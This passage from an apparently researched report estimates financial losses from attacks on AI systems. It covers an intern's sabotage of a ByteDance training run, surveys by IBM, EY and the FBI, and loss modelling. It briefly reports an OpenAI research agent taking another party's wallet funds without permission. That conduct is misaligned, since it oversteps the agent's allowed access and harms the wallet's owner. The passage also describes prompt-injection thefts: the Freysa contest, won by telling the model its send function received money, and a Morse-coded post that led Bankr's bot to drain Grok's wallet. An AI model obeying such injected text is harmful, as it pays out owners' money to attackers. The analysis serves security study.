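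ByteDance publicly described the incident as limited but asked for an unusually large sum in court. Both positions may be honest, since a ruined research project can be expensive without affecting any product. But a company has reasons to reassure its customers and to open a lawsuit with a high claim, and neither statement is an independent measurement of the damage.

The outcome became widely known in October 2026, when Bloomberg reported on a company Tian had founded. According to UDN's *因「嚴重違規」遭解僱…字節跳動前實習生設實驗室 獲注資3000萬美元*, the court found that he had breached his contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan (about $75,000) and forfeit all his wages. The payment is one-sixteenth of what ByteDance had asked for.

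The three sums are easier to compare as computing time. Ai2 assumed $2 per chip-hour when it costed Olmo 3. At that price, they come to:

| Sum | Status | Chip-hours | Time on 8,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Rumour, denied by ByteDance | 5 million | 26 days |
| $1.1 million | Damages claimed | 550,000 | 2.9 days |
| $75,000 | Awarded, besides the wages | 37,500 | 4.7 hours |

The rumour would be true only if a cluster larger than most universities could hope to have did useless work for nearly a month, which seems unlikely for a single research project by one team. The other two rows give only a sense of scale, because the company may have included staff time and delays in its claim, and ByteDance's costs per chip may be quite different.

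The award also doesn't show how much the interference cost ByteDance. The company had sued for losses from a civil wrong, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动前实习生田柯宇初创企业募资3000万美元*, but the court found a breach of contract. A contract can set a payment in advance, whatever the actual damage, and the loss of wages looks more like a penalty than an estimate of damage. The 500,000 yuan that the former intern has to pay is the best-supported sum in the case, but it may not match the company's loss.

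### What Tian did to the training run

Accounts of what Tian did differ. ByteDance alleged that he altered code over two months. IT Home's *挑战李飞飞* (2026) reports that Tian told Bloomberg he had shut down a program another intern was running, to free computing power for other researchers. He called this tit for tat but conceded that it was wrong. am730's *字節跳動實習生涉「模型投毒」被炒 創業估值兩億美元* (2026) reports that he admitted deliberately disrupting and contaminating other people's training because he thought their research less valuable than his own.

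UDN and IT Home both report that he shut down a program, while am730's version came through two other outlets, so their milder wording is probably closer to what he told Bloomberg. But that wording also suits him, since he gave the interview as the founder of a company that investors had just valued at $200 million.

Sabotage can cost more when it lets a training run continue than when it stops the run. The owner of a stopped run notices quickly and can usually restart from the last saved copy. If someone instead alters the code so that the model learns badly, the run can waste weeks of computing before anyone suspects more than an ordinary bug.

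Chinese commentators called the incident "poisoning", and the English-language press picked up the word. Shine's *Former ByteDance intern wins NeurIPS award amid legal battle* says the company is suing Tian for "poisoning" algorithms. Sabotage of a training run is a more accurate description, because ByteDance accused him of tampering with code, not with training data. By both his account and am730's, he wanted the chips, so he had no use for a model with a hidden flaw.

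The ByteDance case is still close to an attack on training with a stated financial loss. Somebody deliberately interfered with a model's training, the company put a figure on the damage in a legal filing, and a court ordered a payment. There is no comparable evidence of financial loss from the Pravda network or the experiments with planted comments.

We can learn very little about open data from the ByteDance case, because Tian was an insider who could already reach the company's machines. He didn't need to buy an expired domain or get a comment through a filter, and ByteDance would have been just as exposed if it had written all its training data itself. Checking the hashes of downloaded images wouldn't have stopped him, but a company can guard against a repeat by restricting who is allowed to stop other people's jobs, reviewing changes to training code and keeping logs.

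Insiders are also far more likely than outsiders to end up in court. ByteDance could name the person, the project and the two months in which the damage happened, and it had a contract with him. A developer who found a few hundred planted comments in a web crawl might be able to work out the cost of retraining the model, but would usually not know whom to sue.

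## Money taken from AI agents that control funds

AI agents that hold cryptocurrency are language models connected to software that can send money. Networks such as Ethereum record every transfer in a public ledger, the blockchain, which anyone can search years later. Losses from these agents can therefore be checked against a record of payments, which nobody could do for the $77 million in Shanghai or the $10 million at ByteDance. These records are some of the clearest evidence of losses in the field, but the confirmed thefts are small and the ledger doesn't show why an agent sent the money.

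### What the ledger records

A cryptocurrency wallet has an address, which anyone can pay into, and a secret key that signs transfers out. When an agent pays, the network records the sending and receiving addresses, the kind and number of tokens (units of a cryptocurrency) and the time. Neither side can delete this record, so it shows how much left the wallet even if the operator lies about a theft.

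The dollar value is less certain because it depends on the market price of the tokens. If few people trade a token, a thief who sells a lot of it will push the price down. White, in *Single attacker steals $2.25 million from three crypto projects*, describes an attacker who made about that much profit from tokens with a considerably higher nominal price. The projects belonged to the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, but the attacker seems to have broken into the companies' systems, and White doesn't mention anyone deceiving an AI agent.

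The ledger entry looks the same whether a stranger persuaded the agent to pay, a thief stole the key, the agent got a number wrong, or the owner moved the money and falsely reported a hack. To tell these apart, an investigator needs the text the agent read and the operator's access logs, and usually only the operator has both.

### Freysa's prize

Freysa was a contest that opened on 22 November 2024. Its organisers gave a language model control of a pool of money and told it never to pay out, and players paid to send it messages that might get it to release the money. Willison (2024), in *0xfreysa/agent*, counted 195 players and 482 messages. He described the contest as in effect a prompt injection challenge with a cash incentive, and noted that anyone could read the program code and the model's instructions.

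The winner told the model that its function for sending money was meant for receiving it, then offered a $100 donation. The model called the function and paid out the whole pool. The pool held 13.19 ether, Ethereum's currency, according to PYMNTS's *Social Engineering Game Exposes AI’s Achilles’ Heel, Experts Say*, or $47,316.05 according to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge*. A post on Freysa's account on the social network X read, "Transfer was approved."

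This game is good evidence that persuasion can make a model break a rule about money, but the payout wasn't a theft. The players knew the terms, the organisers had no reason to want the money back, and most of the prize came from the players' own fees. The first message cost $10, each later one cost 0.78% more than the one before, and 70% of the fees went into the prize pool. At those rates, 482 messages would have cost about $53,000 and added about $37,000 to the prize.

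### AIXBT's dashboard

AIXBT, an agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets, sent 55.5 ether, worth $106,200, to an attacker shortly before 2 a.m. UTC on 18 March 2025. Digital Money Box's *Hacker breaks into AI crypto bot aixbt’s dashboard to snatch 55 ETH* reports that observers first thought somebody had manipulated the model, because another company's software had announced the transfer as a tip.

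The maintainer, known as rxbt, said that the attacker had got into the dashboard operators use to control the agent and entered two instructions. He said the loss was "not a result of agent manipulation", according to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025). AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* nevertheless has "Fraudulent Prompts" in its title. The attacker did type prompts, but through a channel the agent was supposed to obey. Better protection for the dashboard would therefore have stopped the theft, while a model that was better at recognising tricks would probably still have paid.

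rxbt is the only source for this explanation, and he had a reason to prefer it, because people will trust an agent less if any stranger can persuade it to send them money. The Block wrote at the time that the loss could have been either an exploit or a scam. But rxbt also said that he had moved the servers, changed the keys and reported the attacker's addresses to exchanges, which is what an operator would do after a break-in. He did not announce that the ether had been recovered.

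The price of AIXBT's own token fell 15.5% after the theft. The holders' losses from that fall didn't go to the thief, so they aren't part of the sum stolen.

### Grok's wallet

The clearest theft by prompt injection happened on 4 May 2026 and involved two AI systems, Grok and Bankr's bot. Grok is xAI's chatbot, which answers posts on X. Bankr is a trading service whose bot carries out instructions written in ordinary language. Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with its bot, and it had created one for Grok.

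The attacker posted a coded message, reportedly in Morse code, and Grok decoded it in a public reply. The decoded text was an order to Bankr's bot to transfer money. The bot treated Grok's reply as an instruction from the wallet's owner and sent the attacker 3 billion DRB, a little-known token. Grok's wallet had wider transfer rights because it held a membership token. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* describes this membership as a gift from the attacker, while The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok* reports that the attacker discovered it in the wallet.

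A software fault made the theft possible. Bankr had once blocked its bot from acting on Grok's replies, to prevent this kind of attack, but left the block out of the latest version. It restored the block after the theft. The attacker's post is gone, so this repair is useful evidence about the cause. CryptoSlate could not examine the post, and the account of the Morse code in its article *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* relies on what others wrote about it.

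Press reports value the same 3 billion tokens at $150,000, $174,000 and $200,000. The $174,000 figure seems the best one to use because it appears in both John's *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* and the *Q2 2026 Security Report* (2026) by Hacken, a blockchain security company. Bankr's founder said that about 80% of the funds had been returned. Holders of DRB were to discuss whether the attacker could keep the rest as an informal reward for finding the flaw. If the attacker kept it, the loss would be about $35,000.

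The ledger shows exactly how many tokens left the wallet, but it is harder to identify who lost money. The founder said that only whoever controlled Grok's X account controlled the wallet, and that neither Bankr's staff nor xAI's did. The AI Incident Database lists holders of the token among those harmed, although the wallet was not theirs.

### Fourteen more wallets

On 19 May, Bankr announced that an attacker had accessed 14 of its users' wallets and promised to refund all losses. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks* (2026) puts the loss at $170,000 or more. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports that the total was unconfirmed, and that three addresses linked to the attacker held $440,000. Some of that money may have come from people other than these users. Unlike the return of Grok's tokens, a refund would shift the loss from the users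 to Bankr rather than recover the stolen funds.

Yu Xian, founder of the security company SlowMist, attributed the theft to another deception involving Grok and Bankr's bot. But according to his post, this explanation came from a reply by the bot itself. A language model can produce a plausible account of a theft without seeing any evidence, and this account resembles the widely reported theft of two weeks earlier.

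Other details fit stolen keys better. Austen Allred, an entrepreneur who lost ether, saw no sign that anyone else had logged in to his Bankr account, and Bitcoinist takes this to suggest that the attacker had the keys. Bankr told victims to abandon their wallets, create new ones on a clean device and check their computers for malware. A new key protects against somebody who has copied the old one, but it does little to stop a bot from obeying the wrong messages. Bankr may have given this advice as a precaution before it knew how the theft happened, so the cause is best recorded as disputed.

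### Accidents and a story about $45 million

An agent can also lose money without an attacker. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) describes a trading bot that sent $250,000 instead of a small tip, and warns that users are responsible for such mistakes. The loss was larger than the Grok theft, and better defences against prompt injection would not necessarily have prevented it. A limit on the size of a single payment would have helped in both cases.

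In another incident, an agent took the funds itself. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that on 26 June an OpenAI research model used somebody else's wallet without permission to pay fees on a test network. The tokens had little real value, so the case matters for the control of agents but adds almost nothing to total losses.

A loss about twelve times the Grok theft followed bad advice from a chatbot. Exame's *ChatGPT recomenda site falso de criptomoedas* (2026) describes a user who asked ChatGPT where to exchange a token and received a link to a fraudulent site. On 12 June he approved unlimited spending there, and the site's operators took 1.9 million tokens that he valued at about $2.1 million. ChatGPT did not control his wallet, and he signed the approval himself, so the loss counts as phishing rather than theft from an agent.

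The largest figure in circulation is $45 million. *The $45M AI Agent Exploit That Changed DeFi Security Forever* (Noda, 2026), an article on a blockchain vendor's site, attributes it to attackers who fed false price data to trading agents. Another version reaches the same total from two different events. Attackers took $40 million from Step Finance, a company whose executives' devices they had compromised, and impostors took $5 million from customers of the exchange Coinbase. The compromised devices could explain most of the loss without a deceived agent, and the rest came from deceiving people.

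Industry counts also make the story doubtful. The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026) quotes the security company Blockaid, which described a $216,000 theft involving Bankr as the first exploit of an AI agent. Blockaid tracks these attacks and sells protection against them, so it is unlikely to have missed one two hundred times as large. The $216,000 figure could refer to either of the May thefts.

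### The total after sorting

These are the five incidents in which an agent's wallet, or a wallet on an agent's platform, paid out real money:

| Incident | Date | Tokens | Value at the time | Recovered | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freysa | November 2024 | 13.19 ether | $47,316 | Not applicable | Prompt injection, invited by a contest |
| AIXBT | 18 March 2025 | 55.5 ether | $106,200 | None announced | Stolen access to a dashboard |
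| Grok's wallet | 4 May 2026 | 3 billion DRB | about $174,000 | about 80% | Prompt injection and a missing safeguard |
| Bankr users' wallets | 19 May 2026 | Several kinds | at least $170,000 | Refund promised | Disputed |
| Mistaken tip | Reported August 2026 | Not known | $250,000 | Not known | The agent's own mistake |

Somebody who added up the value column would get nearly three-quarters of a million dollars. Most of it disappears when the other causes are removed:

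| What the sum includes | Amount |
|---|---|
| All five incidents | about $748,000 |
| Without the contest | about $700,000 |
| Also without the stolen login | about $594,000 |
| Also without the accident | about $344,000 |
| Also without the disputed theft | about $174,000 |
| After the return of 80% of Grok's tokens | about $35,000 |

Adding the $45 million story would make the starting total about sixty times larger but would not change the final figure. This list covers publicised cases and is not a full count. People noticed the Grok theft partly because the wallet was publicly labelled with Grok's name. If an agent with an unlabelled wallet lost a few hundred dollars, the ledger would show the payment but not that an agent was involved.

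### A small share of cryptocurrency theft

Attackers stole more than $1.1 billion in cryptocurrency in the first half of 2026, in 212 verified incidents counted by Blockaid and reported in The Defiant's *Crypto Hacks Hit Record 212 Incidents in H1 2026* (2026). The $174,000 taken from Grok's wallet is about 0.016% of that total. Adding the lowest figure for the disputed Bankr theft doubles the share to 0.03%.

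A few very large thefts make up most of the total, so it may be fairer to leave them out. Unchained's *Crypto Lost $1.1 Billion Across 212 Exploits in H1 2026* (2026) reports that without the four largest, just over 200 incidents account for about $358 million. They average about $1.7 million each, ten times the Grok theft. Blockaid attributes 74% of stolen funds to compromised keys, signing systems and privileged access, the same kind of attack that AIXBT suffered.

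Other counts differ, mainly for the first quarter. Monthly figures from the security company Nominis, in COINTURK's *Kripto saldırısında 25,6 milyon dolarlık varlık çalındı* (2026), add up to $612 million for January to March, while Bitcoinist gives just over $168 million. For the second quarter, when both May thefts happened, Nominis gives $794 million and Hacken's figures imply about $800 million. Deceived agents account for a tiny fraction of the losses by any of these counts. The same is true of 2025, when thieves took more than $3.4 billion, according to MEXC (2026). AIXBT's loss, which came from a stolen login, was 0.003% of that.

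The risk of keeping money with an agent depends on the losses as a share of the money that agents hold, and no reliable figure for those holdings exists. If agents hold very little, $174,000 could represent a high rate of loss, even though it is a small share of all theft. Blockaid estimates that the use of agents is growing about tenfold a year and expects several more incidents in the second half of 2026, with prompt injection as the leading cause.

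### Banks and shops

These cases help show how an agent at a bank or shop might fail, but they are of very little use in estimating how much money it would lose. A shopping agent that reads sellers' pages could mistake a seller's text for its owner's instructions, much as Bankr's bot mistook Grok's reply for a command. But a bank can sometimes stop or recall a transfer, a customer can dispute a card payment, and a shop can cancel an order before it ships. On a blockchain, the victim generally depends on the thief to send the money back.

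Relying on cryptocurrency cases could bias an estimate of losses in either direction. Cryptocurrency attracts thieves because payments are fast and final, and many of its agents are experiments with few controls, so losses per agent may be higher there than in banking. But a bank's agent could have access to far more money, and banks and shops usually don't have to disclose fraud to the public. A lack of known cases is therefore weaker evidence of safety in banking than it would be on a public ledger.

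Business Today's recent report *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks* describes an investigation by the security company Straiker into criminals who used AI agents against financial institutions in Latin America. The attackers controlled the agents and reportedly got into some customers' accounts. The institutions' names are not public, and nobody has independently verified the claims for all of them. The figure of 400 refers to institutions targeted, not breached. Outsiders could look up the transfers in a blockchain theft, but here the banks would have to release payment records that show which payments an agent had made.

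## Surveys and models that estimate the cost of attacks

Thefts on a blockchain are publicly visible, but banks and most other companies keep their loss records private. Estimates that cover many organisations therefore come from surveys, complaints to the police, and models that multiply an assumed number of attacks by an assumed cost per attack. Some of these totals reach hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. They are much larger than the documented losses mainly because they include ordinary data breaches, fraud against people, and AI projects that went wrong.

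### IBM's survey of breached organisations

The 2026 edition of IBM's yearly study of data breaches covers 602 organisations that had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. The research firm Ponemon Institute conducted the study, and IBM sponsored it and analysed the results. According to IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), the average breach cost $4.99 million, and more than 20% of the organisations reported a breach that targeted an AI model or application. *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson, gives the share as 21%, up from 13% the year before.

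That is about 126 organisations. The figure doesn't give the yearly chance that someone will attack a company's AI, because every organisation in the sample had already suffered a breach. The breaches exposed between 2,590 and 115,380 records each, according to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*, so the sample leaves out many of the attacks that matter here. A company whose model had learned a backdoor from a poisoned dataset, or a tax office that accepted a fake video, would be in the sample only if it had also lost records.

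Many of the breaches that involved AI had ordinary causes. In 27% of them, attackers got in through a connected application, a plug-in or an API (an interface that lets programs exchange data), and in another 27% a cloud service was misconfigured. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 92% of the affected organisations lacked proper access controls for their AI, and attributes many of the breaches to weaknesses in the surrounding systems rather than in a particular model. IBM's count therefore includes both attacks on models and ordinary breaches of systems that contain one.

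The most expensive kind of AI incident was model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs private training data from a model's answers, at an average of $6.07 million per breach. Breaches involving prompt injection averaged $5.89 million. Both averages probably rest on few cases. If prompt injection made up the same share of AI incidents as in 2025, its average comes from about 21 organisations. Twenty breaches at $4.7 million and one at $30 million would produce about the same average. Baker Donelson lists data poisoning among the most expensive types but gives no figure.

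IBM's cost figures also include much more than stolen money. Lost business, together with the work of detecting a breach and alerting the right people, made up 63% of the total. Lost business is hard to measure because a company has to estimate how many customers it would have kept without the breach.

IBM sells security software and advertises some of it in its article about the AI findings. The same article reports that companies using AI and automation for security saved $1.93 million per breach. IBM's commercial interest is likely to influence which findings become headlines.

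### About a dozen reports of data poisoning

The previous year's edition gives more detail on the types of attack. In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), 13% of organisations reported a security incident on an AI model or application that led to a breach. IBM's *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025), a web summary of the same study, gives the sample as 600 organisations, so about 78 had such an incident. The last column below is calculated from that number. Organisations could name more than one type.

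| Type of incident | Share of AI incidents | Organisations (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain compromise | 30% | 23 |
| Model inversion | 24% | 19 |
| Model evasion | 21% | 16 |
| Prompt injection | 17% | 13 |
| Data poisoning | 15% | 12 |

Finding poisoned training data at a dozen companies would be remarkable if the data was open, since investigators have not publicly confirmed any case of poisoned open data changing a deployed model. The survey results don't show whether any of it was. An employee might have altered a company's own customer records, for example.

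Some respondents may also have used the term "data poisoning" loosely. Poisoning is hard to tell from ordinary bad data, and of the organisations with a breach involving an AI model, only 30% had robust checks on their training data and only 32% regularly audited their models. The 19 or so reports of model inversion are surprising too, because the attack takes some skill. Some of those companies may just have had a chatbot that revealed a confidential document. The dozen reports of poisoning are worth following up, but they are weak evidence that anyone poisoned a model, because they don't describe what the attackers changed.

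The survey's costs also provide little information about attacks on AI in particular. In 2025, breaches in which someone attacked an organisation's AI cost $4.46 million on average, and breaches in which the attackers used AI cost $4.49 million. IBM reported that the average for all breaches has since risen 12% to $4.99 million, which means it was also about $4.5 million in 2025. Since an attack on AI cost about as much as the average breach, most of the cost probably came from losing records. Only 23% of the organisations with an AI incident listed financial loss among its effects, so most respondents seem to have defined financial loss more narrowly than IBM did in calculating its total.

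In 2026, the average cost of breaches in which attackers used AI rose to $6 million, about $1 million above the overall average. Part of the difference may come from which companies were attacked. Financial and energy companies had the highest concentration of these attacks, and the average breach at a financial company costs $6.3 million, whether or not attackers used AI. A headline from ASIS International, an association for security professionals, gave $6 million as the average cost of all data breaches.

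### EY's survey of AI risks

The consultancy EY (2025) surveyed 975 senior executives in 21 countries in August and September 2025. Almost all of their organisations (99%) had lost money through "AI-related risks", and 64% had lost more than $1 million. EY conservatively estimated the average loss at $4.4 million. VOI's *Most Companies Experience Financial Loss Related To Risks When Applying AI* (2025) reports that the companies have yearly revenue above $1 billion, so the average loss is less than half a percent of revenue.

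Insurance Journal's *Responsible AI Deployment Linked to Better Business Outcomes* (2025) reports that the most common AI-related risks were breaking AI regulations (57%), harm to sustainability goals (55%) and biased output (53%). None of these requires an attacker. For example, a company could be fined because its chatbot lacked required paperwork. EY's figure is best understood as the cost of any AI failure, and it can't show how much, if any, came from attacks.

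The executives may not have known exactly what caused their losses. When EY asked them to choose the right controls for five AI risks, only 12% answered correctly on average. The 99% figure also suggests that the question was very broad, because few kinds of problems affect nearly every large company.

CIO Dive reports that EY put the combined losses at $4.3 billion. Multiplying the average loss of $4.4 million by the 975 respondents gives $4.29 billion, so the total appears to be the average scaled up to the whole sample, not separate evidence. EY, which sells advice on governance, uses the survey to argue that companies with better AI governance suffer less.

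### Losses from crimes committed with AI

The FBI collects reports from victims through its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists about a million complaints and $20.9 billion in losses. Of these, 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses have the label "AI related", which the FBI introduced that year. The label means only that the complaint contains a reference to AI, and the report discusses AI as a tool for criminals. None of the report's crime types covers attacks on AI systems.

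The table shows the four largest crime types by AI-related losses, followed by the four that come closest to attacks on computer systems.

| Crime type | AI-related complaints | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million |
| Business e-mail compromise | 135 | $30.3 million |
| Technical support fraud | 574 | $19.5 million |
| Romance and similar confidence fraud | 626 | $19.0 million |
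| Data breach | 60 | $4.3 million |
| Malware | 42 | $1.2 million |
| Botnet | 12 | $0.7 million |
| Ransomware | 16 | $0 |

In the first four, criminals use their own AI, which works as intended, to deceive people, for instance with a cloned voice or a fake video of a celebrity recommending an investment. The last four add up to $6.3 million, or 0.7% of the AI-related total, and in many of those cases the AI probably belonged to the attacker as well.

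Losses from attacks on AI could exceed the $6.3 million. The crime types in the FBI's breakdown account for only about $799 million of the $893 million, and a victim who didn't know that a model had failed would have had no reason to mention AI. The label can also cover complaints in which nobody used AI, presumably including a complaint about shares in a fictitious AI company.

The FBI notes that investment fraud as a whole cost more than $8 billion, and takes this as a sign that many victims don't realise how much AI may be involved. The totals alone don't show this, since much of the fraud may have been committed without AI. But some undercounting is likely, because victims don't recognise well-made fakes.

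Combining figures from different sources is also risky. The FBI received 3,963 complaints about data breaches, with losses of $435 million, or about $110,000 each. IBM's average is about 45 times as high because IBM studied different organisations and included lost business. Multiplying IBM's average by the FBI's number of complaints would give $19.8 billion for data breaches alone, nearly as much as the FBI recorded for all internet crime.

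### Frequency times cost

The basic formula for a modelled loss is

expected annual loss = *λ* × *c*,

where *λ* is the average number of successful attacks per year and *c* is the average cost of one. An attack that happens once in 20 years and costs $2 million gives an expected loss of 0.05 × $2 million = $100,000 a year.

A Monte Carlo simulation repeats the calculation with random numbers. For each imaginary year, the computer draws a number of attacks *N* and a cost *X* for each, then adds up the costs:

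*L* = *X*₁ + *X*₂ + … + *X*ₙ, with *n* = *N*.

After many thousands of repetitions, the average of *L* comes very close to *λ* × *c*, provided that an attack's cost doesn't depend on how many attacks there are. The simulation therefore can't correct a bad guess about frequency. But it shows how losses vary from year to year, which is useful to a company deciding how much insurance to buy. In the example, about 95% of the simulated years have no loss, while the rest have losses that may reach millions.

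*Cyber risk quantification for adversarial machine learning attacks* (Malik, Muthalagu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to estimate an expected loss of about $1.6 million a year for one organisation. The estimate depends on the likelihood of an attack and a range of possible costs, but the abstract gives no values for either. A 10% yearly chance of a $16 million loss would produce the same result as two attacks a year at $800,000 each, but a company would prepare for them very differently.

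The $1.6 million also applies to a ransomware attack on a machine learning system. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and it works on any kind of computer. Malik and colleagues tried their framework on evasion and poisoning too, but the $1.6 million does not measure the cost of poisoning a model.

The assumed frequency of attacks can determine whether a defence is worth buying. Suppose a company expects a successful attack on its customer service model to cost $2 million and is considering a defence that costs $200,000 a year and would halve the number of attacks. These figures and those below are invented.

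| Assumed frequency | Chance of an attack in a given year | Expected annual loss | Yearly saving from the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 200 years | 0.5% | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Once in 20 years | 4.9% | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Once in 2 years | 39% | $1 million | $500,000 |

Each tenfold rise in the assumed frequency raises the expected loss tenfold. The defence costs more than it saves in the first two rows, but much less than it saves in the third.

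Records of past attacks narrow the estimate of attack frequency slowly, especially when attacks are hard to detect. If 100 similar companies go a year without an attack, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03 per company per year, because at that rate the chance of seeing no attacks is *e*^(−100 × 0.03), or about 5%. At $2 million per attack, each company's expected annual loss could be anywhere from zero to $60,000. If victims notice only one attack in ten, the upper limit rises to $600,000.

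*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) ranks attacks by risk rather than estimating losses in dollars. The system's owner fills in a questionnaire about how easily a particular attacker could reach the system and how much harm different failures would cause, and software combines the answers with success rates from published experiments. The ranking is a sensible way to decide which defence to build first. Converting it into an expected loss would also require guessing how often criminals attempt each attack, because the experiments only measure how often an attack works when somebody tries it.

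### A claim about card companies

Some loss claims are not based on a model. The security company SentinelOne states in *What Are Adversarial Attacks?* that credit card companies have reported "losses exceeding millions of dollars" after criminals fooled their fraud detectors with carefully crafted transactions. It names no card company, year or report. The amount is also too vague to check, since "exceeding millions" could mean $3 million or $300 million.

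SentinelOne lists a similar example for 2022, in which criminals supposedly made borderline purchases, then riskier ones, until fraud detectors learned to treat the riskier purchases as normal. It again names no bank or source, and the method is plausible enough to make the story easy to believe without evidence. If this happened as described, it would be one of the most important cases in the field, because criminals would have profited from poisoning a model that learns from new transactions. They would have poisoned the bank's own data, not an open dataset.

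The other examples on the list give little reason for confidence. SentinelOne introduces them as documented incidents that show attacks moving from research to active exploitation, but it attributes two of the five to researchers. In one of those two, it says infrared lights fooled facial recognition, but its next sentence is about unreadable number plates.

Repetition can make a claim like the one about the card companies seem well established, as it did with the $77 million attributed to the Shanghai tax fraud. But readers can trace the $77 million to prosecutors, while they can trace the card company claim only to a firm that sells protection against these attacks. That claim shouldn't be included in any total until somebody finds a named victim or an official record.

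### Hidden losses or few attacks

There are few recorded losses from attacks on models, possibly because victims do not notice or disclose them, or because attackers have easier methods and rarely target models.

Companies don't report all their losses from attacks. In IBM's 2025 survey, only 40% of ransomware victims involved the police, down from 52% a year earlier. The FBI warns that its ransomware total of $32 million is artificially low, because some victims report no amount and the figure normally leaves out lost business, staff time and repairs. If companies underreport ransomware, which is obvious to the victim because it comes with a ransom note, they probably underreport less obvious attacks too.

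Attacks on models are also harder to notice. In the 2025 survey, the victims' own security teams discovered only half of the breaches. Outsiders found 31%, and the attackers revealed the other 19%. Neither group is likely to expose a backdoor before the attacker uses it. Eight percent of the breached organisations didn't know whether their breach had involved an AI incident.

Companies often have to report data breaches to regulators, and 32% of the breaches in IBM's 2025 survey led to fines. But these reporting rules may not help much in estimating losses from poisoned models, because they generally concern exposed personal information, and an attacker can poison a model without exposing any.

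There is also good evidence for the other explanation. Fraud against people and businesses accounts for almost 85% of the losses reported to the FBI. A thief who can persuade someone to transfer their savings doesn't need to study the bank's fraud detector. IBM described evasion attacks as relatively rare in 2025, even though it has a commercial interest in the threat. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) quotes IBM's researchers on AI incidents that came from basic gaps in access control and "don't even require attacker sophistication". In cryptocurrency, thefts from deceived AI agents are tiny compared with those that use stolen keys and logins.

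Nobody can tell from known cases how many attacks went unnoticed, but this matters less for theft than for poisoning, because stolen money eventually goes missing from somebody's account. A bank might record the loss as card fraud without noting that a criminal had evaded its fraud detection model. Large hidden losses of this kind are therefore possible, but they would have to be part of the fraud losses that banks already record. A poisoned model that gives slightly worse advice might leave no trace in anyone's accounts. The evidence on theft favours the view that attackers usually have easier methods, but the evidence on poisoning is too weak to settle the question.

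Insurance claims could be better evidence than surveys, because an insurer normally asks for proof before it pays. In 2023, the reinsurer Swiss Re warned that attacks on machine learning could lead to claims, according to PropertyCasualty360's *'Adversarial machine learning' & other potential AI risks* (2023). This was a forecast, not a record of payments. Swiss Re expected the claims to fall under several kinds of policy, including cyber insurance and cover for professional mistakes, so counting only cyber claims would miss some of them. Insurers would also need to record whether someone had attacked the model, since a claim for a wrong decision could look the same whether the model was poisoned or made an ordinary error.
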